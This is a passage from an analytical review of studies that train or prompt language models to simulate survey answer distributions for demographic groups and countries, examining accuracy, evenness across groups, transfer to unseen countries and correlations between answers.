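Suh and colleagues report that training reduced error by 32–46%, but their averages for each model give a range of 32–40%. Giving every answer the same probability produces an error of 0.178, while a fresh sample of the same groups would produce about 0.031. Llama-2-7B was thus barely better than a uniform guess before training, and more than half of its avoidable error, the part above 0.031, remained afterward.

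The result held up when *Prompts to Proxies* (2025), a study of another way to simulate survey respondents, reran the released model and got a distance of 0.1066 on the same benchmark. The study also cautions that using the model on the World Values Survey may require training on that survey's answers.

The largest model was the most accurate before training and gained the least from it, so today's much stronger models may also gain less. Chatbots could benefit more, though, because preference training can make their letter probabilities very lopsided. The chat version of Llama-2-7B started at 0.308, far worse than a uniform guess, because it often put most of its probability on a single letter. Training brought it to 0.109, close to the plain version. On the General Social Survey questions, it was still clearly worse than the plain version, at 0.148 against 0.121.

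### Whether accuracy became more even

To compare groups of different sizes, Suh and colleagues measure how much of the avoidable error training removed:

$$R = \frac{d_{\text{before}} - d_{\text{after}}}{d_{\text{before}} - d_{\text{floor}}},$$

where $d_{\text{floor}}$ is the distance expected from sampling alone. For Llama-2-7B, $R$ was between 38% and 54% in all 22 groups, with an average of 46.7%. They conclude that the gains are balanced and don't favour any particular group.

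Groups can improve by similar proportions and still end up with unequal accuracy. The standard deviation of Llama-2-7B's distances across the 22 groups was 0.017 before training and 0.019 after. Hindus and Muslims account for most of the remaining spread. The distance fell from 0.211 to 0.160 for Hindus and from 0.202 to 0.159 for Muslims, but most other groups ended near 0.10. Llama-3-70B shows the same pattern, with Hindus at 0.157 and Muslims at 0.144 after training.

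Small samples explain part of this. The sampling floor is 0.079 for Hindus and 0.089 for Muslims, against 0.012 for white people. If we subtract each group's floor from its distance, the standard deviation falls from 0.019 to 0.009, so training appears to halve the unevenness. But subtracting the whole floor overcorrects, because when a prediction is far from the truth, sampling error lowers the measured distance about as often as it raises it. We therefore can't tell from the survey data exactly how much worse the model predicts Hindus and Muslims, only that the raw figures overstate the difference.

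### Age groups absent from training

None of the 22 training groups was defined by age, so the results for age show how training on groups defined by other traits affects predictions for age groups. The figures are again for Llama-2-7B on OpinionQA.

| Age | Sampling floor | Distance before training | Distance after training | Avoidable error removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 0.023 | 0.185 | 0.096 | 55 |
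| 30–49 | 0.014 | 0.151 | 0.093 | 42 |
| 50–64 | 0.014 | 0.154 | 0.101 | 38 |
| 65+ | 0.013 | 0.195 | 0.115 | 44 |

Accuracy improved for every age group and became more even across them. The mean distance fell from 0.171 to 0.101, and the standard deviation fell from about 0.019 to 0.008. The gaps between groups therefore shrank by a larger proportion than the average error.

People over 65 were still the worst predicted. Sampling can't be the reason, because they have the lowest floor of the four groups. Before training, the model was least accurate for the youngest and the oldest. After training, its error for the youngest was close to its error for people aged 30 to 49, but its error for the oldest was still 0.022 higher than for that middle group. With the floors subtracted, the error rises steadily with age, from 0.073 to 0.102. Training on examples labelled by age might close this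 gap, but Suh and colleagues didn't train a version that way.

### Testing whether the named group matters

A model could improve for every group just by learning how Americans in general answer surveys. To check this, Suh and colleagues named one group in the prompt and compared the prediction with the real answers of another. If the prompt names people with a postgraduate degree and the model uses that information, its prediction should be closest to the real answers of postgraduates, further from those of college graduates, and furthest from those of people who didn't finish high school.

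In human answers, groups with similar levels of education disagree less. Llama-2-7B reproduced this pattern only after training, and did so across six levels of education, of which only two were in the training data. The trained model also reproduced the human patterns for age, party and ideology. The clear failure was the racial category "Other", where training removed only 27.5% of the avoidable error, perhaps because the category combines people with very different backgrounds.

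The test shows that the group's name moves predictions in the right direction, but not how much of the total improvement comes from the name and how much comes from better knowledge of Americans as a whole.

Models rarely reproduce such patterns. *Population Fidelity* compares which pairs of groups are similar in a model's answers and in the World Values Survey. A rank correlation of 1 means the model orders the pairs by similarity exactly as the survey does. Across 164 combinations of model, question and method of getting answers, the median was about 0.06, even though median accuracy was about 0.83. The tests divide people into hundreds of small groups by country and six other traits, so matching the survey's pattern is harder than ordering six levels of education. Some of the tested models were trained on German or Mexican survey answers, so survey training doesn't reliably teach a model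 which groups differ from each other.

### Did the equal numbers cause the even gains?

Suh and colleagues suggest that the similar gains largely come from giving every group the same number of examples. Their results for groups left out of training are evidence against this. Training removed an average of 43.1% of the avoidable error for the 23 groups with no examples, compared with 46.7% for the 22 groups with thousands each. If training works almost as well with no examples from a group as with 3,229, small differences in the number of examples are unlikely to matter much.

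The data still includes answers from people in the absent groups, because they also belong to trained groups. Every American over 65, for example, has a sex, a race, an income and usually a religion, so older people's answers are part of the figures for those groups. The gain for older people may depend on this overlap.

Suh and colleagues also trained models on random subsets of the data, which reduced every group's data together. A quarter of the examples produced 72% to 78% of the full improvement. This suggests that researchers could use fewer examples from well-predicted groups without predicting them much worse, and put the effort into other groups. The experiment didn't test such an unequal division, however.

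In a study of Singapore, training models on the same number of answers for every group made their accuracy more even across groups, but not equal. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, trained seven small open models to predict the most common answers of 50 groups, using 214 World Values Survey answers for each group. They tested the models on 48 new combinations of traits, such as Malays aged 55 to 64. Accuracy rose by an average of 17.4 percentage points.

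Tan and colleagues also measured how far the predicted answer was from the right one, as a share of the scale, and report that the disparity between groups widened on this measure. That conclusion depends on their disparity scores dividing the spread by the size of the errors. Across the 13 combinations of age and ethnicity, the largest average error fell from 0.313 to 0.215 and the smallest from 0.232 to 0.145, so the gap between them shrank from 0.081 to 0.070. As a share of the largest error, however, the gap grew from 26% to 33%.

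Both descriptions are correct. The gap in prediction error between groups narrowed slightly, which matters to a survey designer who cares how wrong a prediction is. In relative terms, however, groups that were already predicted well, mostly young Chinese Singaporeans, got more than their share of the improvement. Tan and colleagues suggest adding examples from disadvantaged groups or penalizing disparities during training.

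### Training on the five worst-predicted personas

Czolgowski and Iyasele tried an extreme version of giving priority to disadvantaged groups. They built 63 personas (23 Chinese, 23 Slovak and 17 American) from country, sex, age and education, using only combinations with at least ten World Values Survey respondents. They tested three open models, Google's Gemma3-12B, the Polish Bielik-11B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B. The only question was "How important is God in your life?", on a scale from 1 to 10, and each model answered it 100 times per persona.

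For Bielik, the five worst-predicted personas were all American, and for Qwen they were all Chinese. The researchers chose them by the lower end of each distance's confidence interval, so that a persona with an unreliable high score from a small sample wouldn't qualify. They then trained each model on its five personas' most common answers to questions about subjects other than religion, such as politics and family, to test whether training on other values carried over to religion. Bielik had 1,180 training examples and Qwen had 1,003. The researchers didn't train Gemma because the software that ran it didn't give access to its internal numbers.

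The next table gives average distances on the God question, divided by the largest possible distance. The figures after training are calculated from the average changes that Czolgowski and Iyasele report.

| Personas | Gemma, untrained | Bielik before | Bielik after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.250 | 0.436 | 0.520 |
| Slovak | 0.306 | 0.249 | 0.217 | 0.286 | 0.285 |
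| American | 0.293 | 0.288 | 0.277 | 0.348 | 0.301 |
| All 63 | 0.263 | 0.232 | 0.245 | 0.357 | 0.375 |

### No advantage for the home country

Before training, no model was most accurate for its home country. The American Gemma was better at predicting the values of Chinese people than of Americans, and the Chinese Qwen was worst at predicting those of Chinese people. The Polish Bielik also did best on China, but Poland was not in this wave of the survey, so Slovakia stood in for it.

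One question on religion is a narrow basis for judging cultural origin. About 52% of Chinese respondents chose 1, the lowest importance, so a model that gives low answers for Chinese personas is close to most of them. Americans are more divided, with 39% choosing 10 and others at the bottom of the scale, so a model that gives similar answers each time can't match them well. Czolgowski and Iyasele therefore attribute the good scores for China to the shape of the Chinese distribution rather than to knowledge of Chinese culture.

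They say Gemma answered 7 for nearly every persona, whatever the country, but that doesn't fit its score of 0.199. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions can't be smaller than the difference between their averages. The Chinese average was 2.8, so answering 7 every time would give a distance of at least (7 − 2.8)/9, or 0.47. Gemma must have given much lower answers for many Chinese personas.

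Qwen is the only Chinese model and also the smallest, with 4 billion parameters while the others have 11 or 12 billion. Its errors could come from its size, its origin or its preference training. Czolgowski and Iyasele suspect the preference training, because human raters may have preferred answers respectful of religion, but they didn't test a version of Qwen without it.

### How the errors moved to other people

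For Bielik's five American personas, the error fell by an average of 16.8%, and by at least 14% for each. Of the other 12 American personas, six improved and six got worse, so the training didn't help Americans in general. The error fell by 10.4% for Slovak personas. For Chinese personas, it rose by an average of 50.2%, and 20 of the 23 got worse.

After the training, Bielik's five worst-predicted personas were all Chinese. Four were over 65, and the fifth was a woman aged 50 to 64. The worst predicted was a man over 65 with little education, whose distance rose from about 0.125, one of the better scores, to 0.439. The training improved predictions for the personas that had been worst predicted before, but his distance was now higher than the pre-training maximum of 0.365.

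*Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026) describes a milder case of this in prompts for detecting toxic comments. One prompt raised accuracy for Amharic, the lowest-scoring language, by 6.1 points, but German then became the lowest, so the lowest score rose by only 2.4 points. Marchenko and Somov recommend reporting both the gain for the group that started with the worst score and the change in the worst score across all groups. Bielik improved on the first measure but got worse on the second.

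Measuring only the evenness between countries would have hidden the damage. Bielik's average error over all 63 personas rose from 0.232 to 0.245, while the standard deviation of its three country averages fell from 0.048 to 0.025. Much of that fall came from larger errors for China, the best-predicted country.

Czolgowski and Iyasele explain the results by arguing that the training taught Bielik to give higher answers for every persona. This improved its predictions for Americans and Slovaks, whose averages are 6.7 and 6.4, and worsened them for the Chinese. As support, they report a correlation of 0.57 between how much a persona's error increased and how far its country's average is from the American average. Since there are only three countries, the correlation mostly reflects the differences already shown in the table.

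Qwen's results fit a general upward shift too. Its error rose by an average of 13.9% for the five Chinese personas in its training data and by 27.6% for the other Chinese personas, while it fell by 13.5% for Americans. Before training, Qwen already greatly overestimated how important religion was to one of the elderly Chinese men, and its answers moved further up the scale afterward. Because the training answers were numbers on unrelated questions, Qwen may have learned which numbers are often correct rather than anything about Chinese values. Czolgowski and Iyasele instead blame the model's small size and its preference training, and their experiment can't separate these explanations.

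Other models show similar shifts. In *Population Fidelity*, training six models on Mexican answers brought their average answers for Mexico closer to the survey, by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1. But their combined score for reproducing the answers of different groups of Mexicans, and the differences between those groups, fell by 0.010.

### What the contrast shows about dividing the data

The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show that equal training works and targeted training backfires. Suh and colleagues had about 60 times as many examples and trained on full response distributions. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained on top answers, a method that had removed little of Llama-2-7B's error even with equal numbers of examples for every group. They also tested only one question, and their successful case consists of one model and five similar personas. With another question, such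 as one on trust or taxes, a shift that improved predictions for Americans might not have worsened them for Chinese people.

The second experiment does show that training can change a model's accuracy for groups outside the training data. In SubPOP, predictions improved for the absent groups, but these were Americans whose answers were already part of other groups' figures. Predictions got worse for the Chinese personas, who had no such connection to the American training data. A test limited to the five trained personas would have missed this harm. An average over the other 58 would have missed it too, because their average error rose by only 0.019, which was not statistically significant. Gains for Slovaks offset much of the loss for the Chinese.

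Researchers can also keep every group in training and give more weight to those with the largest errors. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, developed a method that solves

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\alpha}\sum_{g}\alpha_g L_g(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $L_g$ is the training penalty for group $g$, and the weights $\alpha_g$ add up to 1. After each example, the method increases the weight of that example's group according to the size of the penalty, then rescales all the weights. A group that becomes the new worst case therefore gains weight in turn, which guards against the kind of turnover that happened with Bielik, at least among groups in the training data.

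They tested this on Gemma-2B, a small Google model, with answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Each example paired a country's most common answer with another chosen at random, and the model learned to prefer the most common one. The changing weights improved results for the worst-predicted country and narrowed the gaps between the five countries, compared with the same training without them. The experiment measured only whether the model ranked the two answers correctly, so it gives little evidence about how well the model predicts response distributions.

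Ramesh and colleagues found that their method has little advantage when groups have equal amounts of data and are equally hard to learn, and they warn that focusing on the worst group can lower average performance. SubPOP's groups have equal numbers of examples but aren't equally hard to predict, so the method might help there. It would probably put more weight on Hindus and Muslims, whose figures contain the most sampling error. Extra weight can't correct that error, and the model may only learn to reproduce it. For these groups, interviewing more people may help more than giving extra weight to the few already surveyed.

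## Training on national answers and testing on new countries

Training on survey answers would be most useful for populations that surveys rarely reach, but the training data is likely to lack those populations too. Suh and colleagues found gains for American groups they had left out of training, though members of those groups also belonged to groups in the training data. Countries don't overlap this way. When researchers held out whole countries, models trained on survey answers still predicted those countries' answers better than models without that training, especially on questions that people elsewhere had answered in the training data. But most of the improvement did not depend on naming the right country.

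### Forty-six training countries and a missing continent

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, trained models on national response distributions from the World Values Survey. Each prompt asks how someone from a named country would answer a question, and lists the possible answers with letters. The model gives each letter a score $z_i$, which the researchers turn into a predicted share:

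$$m_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Training minimizes the same Kullback–Leibler divergence as in SubPOP. Each of the 6,841 training examples covers one question in one country and includes no information about age, sex or income.

The training data cover 46 countries and 150 questions on subjects such as family, trust, migration and corruption. Cao and colleagues held out eight African countries: Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya, Libya, Morocco, Nigeria, Tunisia and Zimbabwe. No African country remained in the training data, so this tests transfer to an entire continent. They also held out 11 countries that they describe as having a medium GDP, including Greece, Mexico, Peru, Thailand and, surprisingly, New Zealand. Nigeria and Morocco are in both sets. A third held-out set contains 61 questions about politics.

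The seven models have between 7 and 32 billion parameters. Two are versions of Vicuna, a chatbot from 2023, and two are versions of Llama-3-8B. The other three are Qwen models that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 model.

The table gives scores averaged over the seven models. A score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so higher is better. For the middle column, the researchers replaced the country's name in the prompt with a randomly chosen one.

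| Countries and questions tested | Untrained | Trained, wrong country named | Trained, right country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| African countries, training questions | 0.710 | 0.805 | 0.841 |
| Medium-GDP countries, training questions | 0.729 | 0.822 | 0.863 |
| Training countries, new political questions | 0.671 | 0.757 | 0.775 |
| African countries, new political questions | 0.708 | 0.772 | 0.793 |
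| Medium-GDP countries, new political questions | 0.717 | 0.790 | 0.809 |

### How much of the gain depends on the country

On the training questions, the average score for African countries rose by 0.131. Nearly three quarters of that gain remained when the prompt named the wrong country, so that part must have come from more general lessons, such as which answers are popular almost everywhere and how to spread probability over the answer letters. Naming the right country added only 0.036. Even this may overstate the name's value, because a wrong name can be worse than no name if it moves the prediction towards some other country.

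The models also learned something about the layout of the questionnaire. When Cao and colleagues shuffled the answer options, the chat version of Llama-3-8B fell from 0.881 to 0.820 for African countries on the training questions. They call this loss small compared with the effect of training, but it is slightly larger than the loss from naming the wrong country, which lowered the same model's score to 0.826.

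A survey designer would also want to know whether the trained model beats the much simpler method of averaging the real answers of the 46 training countries. Cao and colleagues report that this method scores 0.509 for African countries on the training questions, which I find hard to believe because every untrained model scores higher. For new questions, their baseline assumes that all answers are equally common, and they report that it scores only 0.360 for the training countries. But on the paper's sample question, about interest in politics in Andorra, that assumption would score about 0.9 or better. The researchers may have calculated the baselines differently from how they describe them. The scores with the wrong country named better indicate how well a model can do by learning only about people in general.

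Training did not make the predictions more even between the two sets of countries. The average gap between African and medium-GDP countries on the training questions was 0.019 before training and 0.022 after. Cao and colleagues don't report a measure of evenness across individual countries, but they describe how often two trained versions of Llama-3-8B picked a country's most common answer. This accuracy was close to 80% for Ethiopia and Nigeria on the training questions. It fell sharply on the political questions, particularly for Egypt and Tunisia. Among the medium-GDP countries, the models did best on Greece, Nigeria and Peru and worse on Thailand and Mexico.

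Both trained Llama models gave answers that differed less from country to country than people's answers do, as GLM-4-9B's did on trust in family.

### New questions were harder than new countries

Training helped less with the political questions than with the questions used in training. Untrained models scored almost the same on both sets for African countries, so the political ones were not much harder for them. After training, models scored 0.841 on the training questions and 0.793 on the political ones. Using the right country's name also raised the score by only about 0.02 on the political questions, roughly half as much as on the others.

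For some models, the two measures of error give different results. The three Qwen models did about as well on the political questions as on the training questions, or slightly better, by Jensen–Shannon divergence, but all seven models did worse on the political questions by Wasserstein distance in both sets of countries. The Wasserstein results matter more for questions with ordered answers.

Countries in the training data had no clear advantage on new questions. Every model's Jensen–Shannon score was at least as high for African countries as for the 46 training countries, although the Wasserstein distance was always larger for the African countries. Learning Germans' views on family and trust evidently did little to help the models predict Germans' views on politics.

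Cao and colleagues also tested two of the models on the Pew Research Center's international surveys. The chat version of Llama-3-8B improved from 0.617 to 0.767 for ten of the training countries and from 0.613 to 0.755 for the medium-GDP countries, so the improvement extends beyond the World Values Survey. Its most probable answer was the country's most common one on about 56% of questions, up from about 46%, but this is still not accurate enough to replace a poll. Cao and colleagues caution against using such models to simulate surveys today.

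*Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2025) adds a second stage to try to improve on this training, teaching the model how answers shift when one background trait changes and the others stay the same. For Llama-3-8B, the Wasserstein distance fell by a further 21% on new questions in the training countries, but by only 12% for African countries and 9% when both the country and the questions were new. Huang and colleagues suggest that the shifts the model learns from one population may not hold in another.

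Their paper reports results for two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, but its figures for them before the second stage match, to three decimals, those that Cao and colleagues report for DeepSeek's versions of Qwen with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The paper therefore probably isn't a true repeat of the original experiment with newer models, and the gains it reports for the Qwen models may come partly from comparing different models.

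### Ten training countries and individual personas

*DVMap* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer to new countries with personas instead of national averages. Each persona has 11 traits, including country, age, religion, education and income. The researchers trained models on answers to 16 World Values Survey questions from ten countries, rewarding them for choosing the answer that a person with those traits had given. They then tested the models on Australia, Indonesia, Iran, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, Turkey and Vietnam.

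A filter removed answers on which people with identical traits disagreed, but these made up only about 9% of the data. About two thirds of the sample had a combination of traits that nobody else shared, so the filter could not find disagreement with their answers. The remaining data are therefore less unanimous than the filtering might suggest.

The results for Llama-3.2-3B show how differently the two kinds of transfer worked.

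| Test | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Wasserstein distance before | Wasserstein distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New personas in the ten training countries | 36.2 | 49.0 | 0.194 | 0.151 |
| Eight new countries | 36.9 | 48.4 | 0.197 | 0.183 |
| Seven new questions | 34.3 | 36.3 | 0.215 | 0.210 |

Accuracy rose almost as much in the new countries as in the training countries, but the Wasserstein distance fell by only 7%, compared with 23% in the training countries. The model became much better at choosing a likely answer for a Nigerian or a Pakistani, but only a little better at predicting how opinions are distributed in their countries.

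Results on the seven new questions depended on whether similar wording reflected similar attitudes. Accuracy rose by 13 points on a question about confidence in the courts, after training that included one about confidence in the police. It fell by 6 points on a question about trust in people met for the first time, after training on one about trust in people known personally. The two trust questions are worded similarly, but someone who trusts their friends may well be wary of strangers. On the other five questions, accuracy changed by 0 to 3.2 points.

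Zhu and colleagues conclude that personal traits shape values in similar ways across borders. Their results are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that the models learned which answers are common everywhere. In the new countries, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters gained 16.2 points and one with 8 billion gained 5.3. The smaller model may have gained more because it had more to learn about the task itself. Repeating the test with the wrong country in each persona, as Cao and colleagues did, would help separate the two explanations.

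### Right shares with the wrong pairing

All these tests score each question separately. A model can do well on them and still misrepresent people, because the percentage of people who give each answer to two questions doesn't determine how individuals combine those answers. Suppose 60% of a population are satisfied with their lives and 60% are happy. The real people and the simulated people in this table both match those percentages.

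| | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied and happy | 50% | 36% |
| Satisfied but not happy | 10% | 24% |
| Happy but not satisfied | 10% | 24% |
| Neither | 30% | 16% |

Each question gets a perfect score because the real and simulated shares are identical. But the correlation between the answers is $(0.50 - 0.6 \times 0.6)/(0.6 \times 0.4) = 0.58$ among the real people and 0 among the simulated ones. A government using the simulated answers would estimate that 16% of people are both unhappy and dissatisfied, when the real share is 30%.

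In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) asked whether models that imitate demographic groups reproduce the relationships between answers to different questions. They compared two ways of making Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, answer as a member of a group. They either described the group in the prompt or used OpinionGPT, a set of versions of Phi-3-mini that other researchers had trained on posts from Reddit forums such as AskAGerman and AskOldPeople. The ten groups were men, women, people over 30, old people, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans, Middle Easterners, liberals and conservatives. Each version answered 193 World Values Survey questions 500 times.

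Their measure concerns groups rather than individuals. They calculated each group's average answer to each question, and then the correlation between every pair of questions across the ten groups. If groups that care more about religion also tend to disapprove more of divorce, for example, those two questions are correlated. The researchers put the correlations for all pairs into one list for the survey, $u^{\text{true}}$, and another for the model, $u^{\text{sim}}$. The score is the correlation between the two lists:

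$$\rho = \text{corr}(u^{\text{true}}, u^{\text{sim}}).$$

This measure detects small errors that put the groups in the wrong order. Suppose three groups average 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on each of two questions, and a model gets the first question right but predicts 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 for the second. Its average error across the two questions is only 0.07, but it predicts a correlation of −1 when the true correlation is 1. The measure can't detect the error in the example of satisfaction and happiness, because a model that had every group's shares exactly right would also have the right group averages and the right correlations between them.

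| Method | Average distance from the human shares | Score for pairs of questions | Score for pairs of topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group described in the prompt | 0.219 | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| OpinionGPT | 0.198 | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Survey answers with the groups shuffled | – | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| One half of the survey against the other | – | 0.999 | 0.997 |

OpinionGPT came closer to the human shares, but prompting reproduced more of the pattern between questions. Both methods fell far short of the survey's agreement with itself. However, OpinionGPT's correlations between pairs of questions were slightly closer in size to the real ones. Williams and colleagues suggest that training OpinionGPT separately for each group let the versions diverge, whereas prompting uses one model for all groups. OpinionGPT matched the shares less well for Middle Easterners and old people, possibly because Reddit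 has few of them.

The experiment is a weak test of survey training. OpinionGPT learned from Reddit posts rather than survey answers, and its base model is so small that reversing the answer options shifted its average answers by about a fifth of the scale. The researchers reduced this effect by using each order half the time. Still, *Population Fidelity*, which included models trained on survey answers, also found that the similarities between groups in the models' answers barely resembled those between the real groups.

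### Answers that fit together too well

Other researchers have measured how strongly individuals' answers to different questions are related, and often found these relationships too strong in models. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared answers from 28 models with Americans' answers to 52 attitude questions in the 2024 General Social Survey. The simulated people's opinions lined up along a single main dimension much more closely than real people's did. Adjusting for the traits in the personas reduced this alignment far more in the models than in the human data, so the models were evidently deriving many opinions from the same few traits.

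*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports a similar problem in 37 models that answered questionnaires about work. The best model scored 0.81 on reproducing the correlations between answers, while a statistical method without a language model scored 0.95.

These findings are consistent with the example of satisfaction and happiness. When a model answers each question separately, only the persona's traits connect the answers. The answers are almost independent if the traits have little effect on the predictions, but personas with the same traits all hold the same set of opinions if the effect is too strong.

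### Complete questionnaires in new countries

The team behind the shift method has since tested transfer to new countries and the pairing of answers together. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, used 21 questions on personal values from the European Social Survey and 12 questions on teachers' confidence in their own abilities from an international survey of teachers. They measured pairing with Cronbach's alpha, which indicates how consistently people answer related questions. For $r$ questions with answers $Y_j$, it is

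$$\alpha = \frac{r}{r-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j \text{Var}(Y_j)}{\text{Var}\left(\sum_j Y_j\right)}\right).$$

In the example of satisfaction and happiness, alpha is 0.74 for the real people and 0 for the simulated ones.

Training on single questions, as Cao and colleagues did, gave accurate answer shares in new countries. For Qwen3.5-9B on the European survey, the average Jensen–Shannon divergence fell from 0.084 to 0.014, but the average error in alpha fell only from 0.625 to 0.493.

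The researchers then trained a second copy of the model on complete questionnaires, so that it could predict each answer from the person's earlier ones. They used this copy to generate many complete questionnaires, which they weighted so that the weighted share of each answer matched the first model's prediction. In the example, they would start with simulated people whose happiness and satisfaction go together, and count some of them more heavily until 60% are happy and 60% are satisfied. Weighting whole questionnaires largely preserves the links between answers. In new countries, the error in alpha fell to 0.028, while the divergence stayed at 0.014. When both the countries and the questions were new, the error in alpha was 0.078 and the divergence was 0.038.

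Pairing can therefore work in new countries, at least for short sets of closely related questions. The World Values Survey covers much more varied subjects, and neither survey in this test shows whether the method would predict how Ethiopians' views on religion, trust and democracy are related.

For a country that has never been surveyed, the evidence best supports using a trained model to estimate roughly what share of people would give each answer to a question that people in dozens of other countries have already answered. The evidence is weaker for new questions, and weaker still for questions such as trust in strangers, where a similar training question can lead the model to a wrong prediction. Even the best-supported use involves some extrapolation, because researchers can only test predictions for countries with survey results. The models' original training text may already include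 reports of those results, whereas no such reports exist for a country that has never been surveyed.

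## Remedies that do not train on survey answers

Survey answers are costly to collect and missing for many countries, so researchers have looked for ways to make predictions more even without training on them. Jian and colleagues tested four: writing the prompt in the local language, adding a group's known answers to related questions, training the model further on text in other languages, and preference training. They judged each remedy by average accuracy and by the coefficient of variation, which is lower when accuracy is more even across countries. Only adding known answers improved evenness for nearly every model, and each use of that remedy requires survey data.

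### Prompting in the local language

A prompt in Arabic might lead a model to rely on what Arabic speakers have written about themselves rather than on what outsiders have written about them. Jian and colleagues tested this for 27 countries where Chinese, Arabic, Spanish or English is a main language. They left out Llama-2-7B, which handles languages other than English poorly. They gave the other eight models the survey's own translations of the questions and described the person in the same language. The English and local-language versions both stated the country, so the comparison isolates the effect of language.

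Accuracy usually rose. The gains were modest for Chinese and larger but less consistent for Arabic and Spanish. But the Llama-3 models became less accurate for Arabic-speaking countries, and Qwen2.5-3B became less accurate for Spanish-speaking ones.

Evenness improved or held steady for GLM-4-9B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Jian and colleagues attribute this to balanced gains across the three languages, which is hard to reconcile with Llama-3-70B's losses in Arabic. The other four models became less even, with some language groups gaining so much that they overtook the English-speaking countries.

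Qwen2.5-3B is the clearest case. With local-language prompts, its coefficient of variation was 0.1035, the highest of the eight models, and its country scores ranged from about 0.48 to about 0.68. With English prompts, the scores for all 59 countries in the full study fell between about 0.48 and 0.59. Switching to local languages therefore raised the top of the range by at least 0.08 but did not raise the bottom.

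### Freedom or security in Jordan

The language of the prompt can reverse a model's answer to a single question. Question 150 of the World Values Survey makes people choose between freedom and security. About 70% of Americans choose freedom, while 90% of Jordanians choose security. When Jian and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B answer in English as people from Jordan, it gave freedom a probability of 100%. In Arabic, it gave security a probability of 79.2%.

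For the English prompt, the average of the human and predicted shares is 0.45 for security and 0.55 for freedom. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.45} + 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.55}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1}{0.55} \approx 0.76,$$

which makes the accuracy 0.24. The same calculation for the Arabic prompt gives 0.98.

The model might favour security for any country when the question is in Arabic, so this example does not show that it had information about Jordanians' values that the English prompt failed to elicit. Asking it in Arabic about Americans would show whether it has this tendency. Jian and colleagues also chose the example for the sharp contrast between the two countries, so it is far from typical. Across the 27 countries, Qwen2.5-72B's average accuracy with local-language prompts was only 0.638.

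Language does little when the prompt doesn't name the country, as the results of Wedgwood and colleagues showed for four newer models.

### Adding a group's answers to related questions

A model given only a description such as "aged 18 to 24, from Ethiopia" has little to base its predictions on except stereotypes. Jian and colleagues therefore added the same group's real answers to three other survey questions. In their sample prompt, the model has to predict how important family is to young Ethiopians with fairly high incomes. The prompt first states that this group is 100% likely to call both religion and work "very important". For friends, the figures are 62.5% "very important" and 37.5% "rather important".

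The simplest way to choose the three questions is by word overlap. BM25, a standard search formula, scores every other question by the words it shares with the target, giving rare words more weight. The survey asks about family, religion, work and friends in nearly identical sentences, so when the target is about one of them, BM25 easily finds the questions about the others.

The researchers compared this with three other methods. One uses the model's internal representation of each question to find questions with similar meanings. The second has the model write a short reflection on the target question and its possible answers, then searches with the expanded text. The third picks questions whose key concepts often appear together in academic publications.

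The table compares predictions without added answers to predictions with answers chosen by word overlap. The last column gives the coefficient of variation when the model expanded the query.

| Model | Accuracy, no added answers | Accuracy, word overlap | Coefficient of variation, no added answers | Coefficient of variation, word overlap | Coefficient of variation, expanded query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
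| GLM-4-9B | 0.739 | 0.768 | 0.0486 | 0.0255 | 0.0259 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.675 | 0.746 | 0.0286 | 0.0223 | 0.0208 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.642 | 0.607 | 0.0430 | 0.0252 | 0.0275 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.628 | 0.711 | 0.0451 | 0.0265 | 0.0340 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.627 | 0.710 | 0.0363 | 0.0223 | 0.0212 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.623 | 0.642 | 0.0450 | 0.0385 | 0.0364 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 | 0.637 | 0.0546 | 0.0372 | 0.0433 |
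| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.539 | 0.608 | 0.0446 | 0.0400 | 0.0716 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.538 | 0.594 | 0.0526 | 0.0343 | 0.0434 |

With word overlap, all nine models became more even and eight became more accurate. GLM-4-9B became more even because its accuracy for the worst-predicted country rose from about 0.66 to 0.71, while its accuracy for the best-predicted country stayed at about 0.80. Llama-2-7B instead got worse on its best-predicted country, falling from 0.69 to 0.65, and stayed at about 0.58 on its worst. Jian and colleagues suggest that this older model has trouble using the extra information and following the required format.

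The result held on the International Social Survey Programme's questions in 20 countries, where word overlap raised the nine models' average accuracy from 0.598 to 0.648 and lowered their average coefficient of variation from 0.040 to 0.024.

Gaps between countries can shrink without becoming less closely linked to national wealth. ChatGLM3-6B's gaps shrank, but those that remained followed national statistics such as income and governance more closely than before. GLM-4-9B, by contrast, improved most for lower-income countries.

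### When the model expands the query

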